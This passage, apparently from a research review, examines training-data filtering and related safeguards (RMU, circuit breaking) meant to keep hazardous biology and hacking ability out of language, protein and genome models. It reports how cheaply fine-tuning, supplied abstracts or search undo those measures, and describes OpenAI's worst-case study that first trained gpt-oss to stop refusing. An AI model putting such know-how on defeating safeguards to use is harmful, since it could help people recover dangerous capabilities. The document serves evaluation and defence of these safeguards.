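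Applying RMU to a filtered model added only about 50 per cent to the fine-tuning needed at this size. Suppression therefore seems to work better when applied during pretraining than when added at the end. Starting it partway through pretraining gave still more resistance, but did more damage to other subjects in the larger models. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training a model may not yet represent medicine separately from related subjects, and that larger models may begin to do so sooner.

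The results in the document filtering column are discouraging. The largest model needed slightly less fine-tuning to catch up than the smallest, despite having about nine times as many parameters and training on about nine times as much text. In the pretraining experiments, filtering held back medical knowledge more as models grew, but in this series the filter did not become any harder to undo.

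Token filtering's advantage over document filtering also looks smaller here than in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Undoing token filtering took 2.2 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering at 1 billion parameters, whereas their figures imply almost nine times as much at 1.8 billion. The models differ in size and the filters removed different amounts of text, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

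In absolute terms, even the suppressed model was very easy to restore by this measure. Training a model with a billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens takes a modern processor about half a minute. The suppressed model also kept less of its lead on medical exam questions. After Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning to about 16 million tokens, or 0.08 per cent of the amount used in pretraining, its loss on these questions was still higher than the document-filtered model's but no higher than the token-filtered model's.

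### Why 0.1 million tokens in one study and over 305 million in another

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had not caught up after 305 million, about 3,000 times as many. Both groups removed whole documents from web text, and the difference in results comes mainly from what they measured.

Glarou and Jaggi measured loss averaged over every token in a medical paper. Much of a paper consists of standard phrases, common medical words and the usual way of reporting results, which a model can learn quickly. At the average length of the WMDP papers, 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers. Nobody would learn much medicine from 16 papers, so most of the gap in loss must have had causes other than missing medical knowledge.

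The comparison also favoured the filtered model, because it was fine-tuned on PubMed papers and the unfiltered model was not. The unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages. The filtered model could therefore match its loss on PubMed text with less medical knowledge, by being more familiar with how such papers are written.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on specialist facts. General familiarity with scientific writing helps little with such questions, and many of the facts probably appear in only a few of the 24,453 papers, so the models had to learn them more or less one at a time.

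The 1-billion-parameter model was also trained on far less text, roughly 20 billion tokens compared with 550 billion for O'Brien and colleagues, so its unfiltered version had not learned much medicine and was easy to match. As a share of the pretraining text, 0.10 million tokens is about 0.0005 per cent and 305 million is about 0.055 per cent, a difference of roughly 110-fold rather than 3,000-fold.

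The subject matter may explain some of the remaining difference. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models had kept biology and seen the medical remarks in other documents, so they had less to learn.

The test on specialist facts is more relevant to a developer worried about weapons, because a low loss on virology papers is not dangerous in itself. But neither experiment measured how much fine-tuning would restore a model's ability to help someone through a long practical task. The 20-fold gain from suppression compares methods on only one measure, and it might be larger or smaller for specialist facts. Testing this on models like those of O'Brien and colleagues would be an obvious next step.

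### Giving the model the missing text

A user who has the missing information can put it in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous WMDP papers. They instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a multiple-choice question about each one that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models then answered each question without the abstract (closed-book) and with it (open-book).

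The filtered models did well on the open-book version of the test, but models with circuit breaking did poorly, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous biology wherever the text comes from. The two methods therefore protect against different things, which is a good reason to combine them. Circuit breaking seems bound to hinder some legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher who pastes in a paper would get the same poor answers.

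Every defence, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, failed when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts. Fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, and the abstracts supplied the information that filtering had removed.

A filtered model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage when the model is closed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train its model on filtered data and connect the model to a database of dual-use research only for trusted users.

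Most people would supply the text through a search tool rather than paste it in by hand. O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that a model would probably add little in such cases, because people could use the search tool themselves. If a page gives clear instructions, someone who can find it can also read it, so a model that repeats the instructions adds no danger.

This is persuasive for a single clear page, but less so when the information is scattered or hard to use. A person could find the French version of the pancake recipe and not understand it, or find the scattered fragments and not notice that they belong together. A model with a search tool could translate the recipe and combine the fragments, adding labour and skill to text that was already available. Models now often work as agents that search, read and compare many documents with little supervision, so they can do far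 more of this than the chatbots of mid-2025.

Filtering might still hinder an agent that can search, because a model trained without text on a subject may search for the wrong terms or fail to tell a reliable page from a wrong one. The open-book test did not measure this, because it gave the model the right abstract every time and asked one question about it. An agent would have to find the abstract among thousands of others and combine it with information from elsewhere. How much filtering slows the agent down depends partly on its general reasoning, which filtering is meant to preserve. To measure how much of the gap remains, researchers could give filtered and unfiltered agents the same search tool and test them on a harmless subject that the filter had removed.

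## Protein and genome models trained without viral sequences

Developers who filter text have to infer which documents are hazardous. Unwanted sequences are much easier to find in protein and genome databases, because every entry is labeled with its species and biologists have an accepted measure of sequence similarity. Experiments on biological models therefore show what filtering can achieve when finding the unwanted material is not the main difficulty.

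### Species labels and homologues

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. The widely used ESM-2 models, for example, train by predicting a hidden 15 per cent of the amino acids in each sequence from the rest. Natural selection removes most changes that stop a protein from working, so a model that predicts well has learned something about which changes leave a protein working.

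A developer can remove viral proteins by looking up each entry's species in a standard classification of organisms, but the labels still need some checking. When Maiwald and colleagues matched official lists of dangerous pathogens to this classification, they had to add nine groups by hand and remove one false match. They also added three hantaviruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record.

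Labels can also miss proteins that closely resemble viral ones. Viruses pick up genes from their hosts, and some leave copies of their own genes in a host's genome, so the database may list a viral protein's homologue (a protein descended from the same ancestor) under a human or a bacterium.

The usual way to find homologues is alignment, which lines up two sequences, with gaps where needed, and counts the positions where they match. KITTEN and SITTING, read as amino-acid sequences, match at four of seven positions, or 57 per cent, although they share no run of five letters. Maiwald and colleagues counted a protein as a homologue if at least 30 per cent of its positions matched a viral protein in an alignment covering at least 80 per cent of both proteins.

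Fuzzy text matching would be useless for two proteins that match at only 30 per cent of positions. If those positions are randomly distributed, five in a row match with probability 0.3^5, or about one in 400. The Jaccard similarity would be around 0.001, far too low for MinHash to find the pair. Alignment works because related proteins tend to keep their amino acids in the same order, and because a 30 per cent match over most of a protein's length is unlikely to be chance.

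Aligning words would find some edited texts too, such as the pancake recipe with every fifth word replaced, but probably not the crêpe paraphrase or the French translation. Someone can also write the same recipe without having seen the first, so the two texts may not be related by descent. In a roughly similar way, unrelated proteins sometimes evolve the same function, and a search for homologues would miss them.

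### The ESM-2 experiment

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published the most thorough test of filtering on protein models. They trained ESM-2 models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens (one token is one amino acid). The data came from UniRef50, a public collection of 49.9 million entries, each representing a group of similar proteins. They compared models trained on unfiltered data with models trained on data passed through one of four filters, each of which removed everything the narrower ones did.

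| What the filter removed | Entries removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from human-infecting viruses | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and their homologues | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered model and those with the two widest filters. They gave all the models three kinds of test:

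- **Predicting hidden amino acids.** The group measured the loss on 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral sequences that it had kept out of training.
- **Predicting the effects of mutations.** The model scores a mutation by the logarithm of the probability it gives the new amino acid minus that of the original one. The group compared the ranking of these scores with laboratory measurements from 31 viral and 186 non-viral experiments. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.
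- **Predicting contacts.** The group used the model's internal activity to predict which amino acids, at least 24 places apart in the chain, lie close together in the folded protein. For a protein of length L, the score is the share of the L most confident predictions that are correct.

The table shows how filtering changed the models' performance on viral proteins. The first two results columns compare models trained without any viral proteins to models trained on unfiltered data, and the last gives the further increase in loss when the group also removed homologues.

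| Parameters | Increase in loss | Change in rank correlation | Further increase in loss without homologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.0007 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 0.086 |

A loss increase of 0.173 means the typical probability given to the correct amino acid fell by about 16 per cent. The changes in rank correlation are statistically significant only for the two largest models. Contact prediction on viral proteins also got worse, by 2.8 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter model.

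Filtering barely affected performance on non-viral proteins. The loss on them changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and contact prediction improved by 0.6 points in the largest model. From the smallest size to the largest, rank correlation on non-viral proteins rose by 0.232 in the unfiltered model and 0.231 in the filtered one. On viral proteins, it rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered model and 0.071 in the filtered one. The filtered model therefore gained about a third as much from scale on viral proteins as the unfiltered model did, presumably by applying what it had learned from other organisms.

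### One family of viruses

Most of the drop in performance was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Six of the 31 viral experiments on mutations involved retroviruses. In the largest model, the average correlation for those six fell by 0.342, which accounts for just over half of the total fall. Retroviruses were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any decline. In the nine experiments on the family that includes influenza, the average correlation fell by only 0.018. Retroviruses also accounted for about 78 per cent of the increase in loss among families with at least 20 test sequences.

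Filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, while a developer may care more about other viruses. At 650 million parameters, filtering raised the loss by 0.361 on human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, but by only 0.070 on those that are, excluding influenza A, and by 0.008 on influenza A. The average increase of 0.125 across all viral proteins therefore overstates the effect on the listed pathogens.

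ESM-2 is also a fairly weak model of viruses even without filtering. On 18 viral experiments from a later test by the group, the unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model had a correlation of about 0.257, compared with 0.141 for the model trained without viral proteins or homologues. Other protein models do better, so the same filter might have a larger effect on them. Longer training might also increase the effect. At 650 million parameters, the gap in viral loss between the two kinds of model grew from 0.058 early in training to 0.147 at the end. The group stopped after 150,000 steps, while the original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000. The group trained each model only once, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

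### What removing homologues added

Removing homologues also removed about 1.9 million non-viral entries, more than four for every viral one. This made no measurable difference in the smallest models, but at 3 billion parameters it increased the viral loss 1.5 times as much as removing the labelled viral proteins had. At 650 million parameters, contact prediction on viral proteins fell by 3.6 points when the group removed homologues and by 1.7 points when it used species labels alone.

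Larger models seem to learn more about viral proteins from related proteins, so a filter based only on labels becomes less effective as models grow. The wider filter had little effect on performance on non-viral proteins, where the loss stayed within 0.006 of the unfiltered model's, possibly because the corpus still contained 47 million other proteins.

The narrower filters mostly affected the virus families they removed. At 650 million parameters, removing human-infecting viruses had little effect on predictions for other families. This helps developers who want to preserve research on plant viruses or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). But the model also keeps most of its knowledge of any family the filter doesn't cover.

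### The cost of restoring performance

The group tested how easily someone could reverse the filter by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 1.31 billion tokens of the removed viral proteins. It counted performance as restored once the model's average score matched the unfiltered model's. At 3 billion parameters, the most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Restoring the average score on mutation effects took less than a third as much computation as the upper end of that range. By the same method, pretraining a model of this size would cost about $19,000.

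Fine-tuning that restored performance on viral proteins slightly harmed performance on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the loss on non-viral proteins rose by between 0.011 and 0.026. That is more than filtering had changed it, but far less than the gap on viral proteins that fine-tuning closed.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also recovered part of the ability. The group trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral mutations, and its correlation on viral ones rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63 per cent of the gap to the original unfiltered model, compared with 33 per cent on a separate set of viral experiments. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead by 0.091, so the filtered model probably became better at predicting the effects of mutations in general. However, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered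 language models on Wikipedia text and found no change in scores on hazardous biology.

The cost estimates leave out data collection, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the sequences are public. The species labels that let a developer remove viral proteins in minutes also make those proteins easy to find again. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to some of the data. They find it encouraging that their models needed data from a virus family to predict it well. But such controls would come too late for sequences that are already public.

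### Why studies disagree about scale

Maiwald and colleagues expected larger models to need fewer tokens to recover. Larger models did improve more per step, but filtering had set them back further, which outweighed their faster learning. The number of tokens needed for recovery, as a share of pretraining tokens, grew with model size, whereas in Rathi and Radford's language models it shrank.

The table shows the computation and the number of tokens needed to restore the loss on proteins from bacteriophages and unclassified viruses, the viral group that was slowest to recover. One exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations, and the token counts follow from the computation each model needs per token. The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

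| Parameters | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Tokens (billions) | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.26 to 0.39 | 0.08 to 0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.92 to 1.05 | 0.29 to 0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 0.79 to 1.31 | 0.25 to 0.42% |

The token ranges for the two largest models overlap, so on this test it is clear that the share grows only for models up to 650 million parameters; beyond that, the trend is uncertain. On mutation effects, however, the number of tokens needed kept rising, from at most 0.26 billion at 650 million parameters to between 0.26 and 0.39 billion at 3 billion parameters.

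Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two groups chose the amount of pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text. In the protein experiment, a 20-fold increase in parameters raised the number of tokens needed for recovery two- to fivefold. If pretraining data had also increased 20-fold, the same amounts of fine-tuning would have been a smaller share of pretraining data for the larger model. This comparison is rough, because longer pretraining would probably have widened the gap that fine-tuning had to close.

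The absolute cost matters more to someone trying to reverse a filter. The cost rose roughly in line with model size from 650 million to 3 billion parameters. If that continued, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost about $5,000 to $8,000.

### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Developers have released biological models trained on filtered data. In 2025, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a genome language model trained to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training versions with 7 and 40 billion parameters on up to 9.3 trillion tokens. They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data but kept bacteriophages.

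Evo 2 predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When the developers tried to make the model produce proteins from human viruses, the results were close to random. They warn that further training on a specific task may get around the exclusion.

According to the model card *esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers of the protein model ESM3-open removed virus-related data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins as safeguards. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. Maiwald and colleagues report that the filtering greatly reduced ESM3-open's ability to predict mutation effects in viral proteins but did little damage elsewhere.

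Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested how well Evo 2's data exclusion survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of human-infecting viruses and another, as a control, on bacteriophage genomes. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Random guessing among the four nucleotides gives a perplexity of 4.

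On 12 viral genomes that the model had not seen, the median perplexity was 3.83 before fine-tuning, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 after training on human-infecting viruses. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. On the genomes used for fine-tuning, perplexity fell to 2.16, so the model learned those genomes much better than it learned anything general about viruses.

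The group also tested whether the models could identify which mutations help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies, although none had trained on that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original model and the control did no better than chance. The model trained on human-infecting viruses scored 0.59, and an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. This is evidence of a partial recovery, though not a very useful one. Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have limited its performance. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the lost ability came back.

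*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger recovery with more data. Fine-tuning for 28.9 processor-hours raised Evo 2's average correlation with measured mutation effects in human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an ESM-2 model trained without a virus filter. ESM-2 is itself weak on viruses, so coming close to it does not show strong performance.

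Wei and colleagues also found that what the model learned about some species carried over quickly to another species in the same genus, but much less to other genera. Perplexity on an unseen genus fell by about 20 per cent in one virus family and did not fall significantly in another. A filter that removes individual species is therefore likely to be weaker than one that removes whole genera or families. This is consistent with the ESM-2 results on homologues.

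### What carries over to text

The ESM-2 filter removed essentially every entry labeled as viral, and no text filter can demonstrate recall that high. Fine-tuning still reversed the filter's average effect for less than $80. Even a perfect text filter would not prevent this kind of retraining, although hazardous documents are harder to collect than viral sequences because they have no species labels.

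The homologue results suggest that larger language models will also learn more from material related to what a filter removed. Developers of protein models can measure how closely sequences are related and delete those close to the removed ones with little loss, but no threshold like 30 per cent identity exists for separating hazardous related text from useful related text.

The two kinds of model also differ in who could misuse them. Using a protein model's predictions requires biological training, and people with that training are more likely to be able to fine-tune a model or find a colleague who can. Fine-tuning is probably a bigger obstacle for the novices whom text filters are meant to hinder. Maiwald and colleagues caution that their tests measure ability on viral proteins, and that no established method converts a change in test scores into a level of risk.

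## What developers of released language models disclose about filtering

Companies that release general language models tend to publish less about their filtering than researchers who study filtering or developers of biological models. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer had precisely described what it filtered, how, how much, or how it judged success. Researchers who study filtering usually publish their methods, the amount of text they removed and the scores of an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, report that their mildest filter deleted 0.94 per cent of documents from the main training stage and 2.02 per cent from the final stage. The developers of biological models such as Evo 2 and ESM3-open at least name the kinds of organism they excluded.

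OpenAI's account of its open-weight model gpt-oss still fits that description. The Chinese company Moonshot AI disclosed more in October 2026, when it published test scores with and without filtering for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Model | Subject | Method | Amount removed | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024, closed) | CBRN, among other harmful content | Moderation tool and classifiers | Not given | Not given |
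| gpt-oss (2025, open) | Mainly hazardous biology | GPT-4o's CBRN filters, plus halving of some biology datasets | Not given for the filters | Comparison with a different model, for the halving |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026, open) | Computer security | Removal of security data and tasks | Not reported | Comparison with a version trained without the removal |

### OpenAI's filters

OpenAI states in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes those filters briefly, naming the company's Moderation API, which flags harmful text, and "safety classifiers", which also screened for hateful and violent content.

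OpenAI's disclosure omits most of the details that mattered in the published experiments, such as the definition of hazardous text, the threshold for removal and the languages covered. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold some of these details, because they could help people find the removed material or write text that gets past the filter. Publishing the percentage of documents removed would carry little of that risk.

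In its study of worst-case fine-tuning, OpenAI also reported cutting several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. If this means deleting half the pages at random, a fact that appears on 20 pages has about a one in a million chance of disappearing. Facts on only one or two pages are much more likely to disappear, but random deletion is as likely to remove a harmless page as a dangerous one.

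To test whether the filtering had an effect, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose training data was not filtered in this way. The two models score similarly on general science and mathematics tests, so gpt-oss should have been worse at biology if the filtering had worked. After training both models in the same way not to refuse requests, OpenAI found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology.

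This is weak evidence against filtering. OpenAI presents it under a heading about the impact of filtering but doesn't state whether o4-mini's training data had also gone through the CBRN filters. If it had, the comparison tests only the halving of general biology data, and the effect of the filters is still unknown. The models may also differ in size, training data and later training, any of which could hide a loss of biological knowledge.

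### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the study mainly to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become in other people's hands. It simulated a skilled attacker who could spend over a million dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. It first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero without harming other abilities.

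With further fine-tuning and access to web search, the model improved on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat the human expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats, but remained far below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after targeted practice.

OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on the company's other biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web search. Fine-tuning for computer security made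 little difference, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They mostly concern marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds beyond that of existing models. The company warned that a series of releases could still make open models dangerous, even if no single release clearly increased the danger.

The study is weak evidence about the filters because the simulated attacker never trained the model on the documents they removed. OpenAI acknowledges that adding these documents back might have increased the model's abilities further. The model could also search the web for facts missing from its training data, so a high score doesn't show that the filters missed those facts.

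### Moonshot's comparison with and without security data

Baptista reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) that Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training while keeping general coding skills. The company has since published the model's weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained.

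Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at hacking during the later stages of training. The company traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. It removed both for the open release.

Moonshot then tested the model on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Within three attempts, a version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0 per cent. The released model is still very capable, although the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

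Neither Baptista nor Maier gives the size of the test. The two percentages match 19 and 17 successes out of 21 tasks. If the test was that small, the results differ by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. The percentages would also fit some much larger tests, for which the difference would be more convincing.

The experiment is not a clean test of pretraining filtering either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it had probably learned a lot about security before the removal began. Rathi and Radford found that filtering is much less effective when it starts late. Hacking ability is also hard to isolate because it depends heavily on the general coding skills that Moonshot wanted to keep.

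Like OpenAI, Moonshot justified its release partly by comparison with other models. Baptista quotes the company as aiming to avoid open releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company says that closed models released three or more months earlier are still ahead of K3.1 Pro. It also argues that open models help defenders, for instance by letting organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. Under this policy, filtering only has to keep an open model somewhat behind the leading closed ones, so the acceptable level of hacking ability rises whenever the closed models improve.

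Moonshot may soon also have legal reasons for restraint. Baptista reports that export controls China had proposed the week before would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. As reported, the draft covers what the technology can do and doesn't require developers to filter their training data.

### Why outside tests need an unfiltered twin

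The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released Kimi K3.1 Pro on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model attempts a long attack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new ranges. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest range. In July, AISI had estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks, and it found that this gap had broadly held.

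These results support Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro is behind the frontier, but they can't show how much filtering reduced its abilities. Measuring that would require a second model trained the same way on unfiltered data. The effect of filtering on a test is the difference between the two models' scores, but outside evaluators usually have only the filtered model's score.

Comparing K3.1 Pro with its predecessor, Kimi K3, is a poor way to measure the effect of filtering. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 jointly with AISI. On average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than K3 despite the removal of security data from its training set. The likely cause is its much longer post-training, and comparing only these two models cannot separate its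 effect from that of filtering.

Low scores can be just as misleading. CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so refusals don't explain its results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. A model trained on another model's outputs might do well at common tasks but remain weaker at skills that those outputs rarely demonstrate. If Moonshot had announced that it filtered K3's training data, the same low scores could have been mistaken for evidence that the filter worked.

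Twins are rare partly because they are expensive. OpenAI says training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours. At $5 an hour, a twin of that model would cost about $10 million, and a twin of the smaller one a little over $1 million. Moonshot's comparison was probably much cheaper because both versions could start from K3. Maier suggests asking other developers to report the same comparison. They could do this without releasing the unfiltered model, and could let an outside evaluator test it privately.

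### Whether to rely on filtering

Anthropic investigated filtering as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at the company, said publicly that removing only text directly about weapons had fairly small effects on what models could do, while broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought that making models truly unhelpful to weapon-makers would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content.

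Wei gave no figures and did not describe the filters or the tests, so it is hard to know how far the conclusion applies to other developers. The small effect is consistent with the three-point drop in Anthropic's published experiment. But the developer of an open-weight model has more reason than Anthropic to accept an imperfect filter, because it cannot screen conversations as Anthropic can with its closed models.

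Even for open models, filtering has become harder to defend as the main safeguard. In autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* study, warned that companies might be treating filtering as a robust solution, although fine-tuning and prompts can supply the missing material. O'Brien was concerned that the study had been too optimistic. O'Brien also doubted its argument that a model adds little when people can use a search tool themselves, because the argument now seemed too dependent on the chatbots of 2025. Agents can greatly help even someone who already has the relevant skills. O'Brien called on developers to invest in ways to stop open models from learning the dangerous material later or reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt, and expects this research to be difficult.

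Neither OpenAI nor Moonshot has claimed that filtering is enough. OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, and Moonshot published a high score for its filtered model. The greater danger may be that people misinterpret such announcements. Someone who reads that a company has "curbed" a model's hacking ability could easily conclude that little of it remains.

The case for filtering is stronger when a company controls access to its models. O'Brien has suggested pretraining a model on filtered data and then making two versions. The general version would go through ordinary post-training and be available to everyone. The second version would first be pretrained further on the removed documents and other sensitive material, and would be available only to registered users, such as biologists.

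This plan takes advantage of how easily filtered models relearn. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.4 per cent of documents. If these were of average length, training on them once would raise the cost of pretraining by less than a tenth. The company would also have to repeat the post-training and safety tests for the second version.

O'Brien guesses that the general version would suit more than 99 per cent of users and might still be useful up to the first year of a PhD. The remaining users would include many of the scientists for whom the sensitive knowledge is most valuable. Vetting could easily exclude some of these scientists, such as those at small institutions, and would not reliably reveal users' intentions.

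Filtering can still help a company that keeps its model closed and monitors conversations, because monitoring sometimes fails and someone might steal the weights. In either case, an attacker with only the filtered version would have more work to do. When monitoring works, the filter may be redundant. The company has to monitor agents anyway because they can look up missing facts, and monitoring good enough to stop that could also restrain an unfiltered model.

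A company that wants to release open weights could publish the general version and keep the fuller one on its own servers for vetted users.
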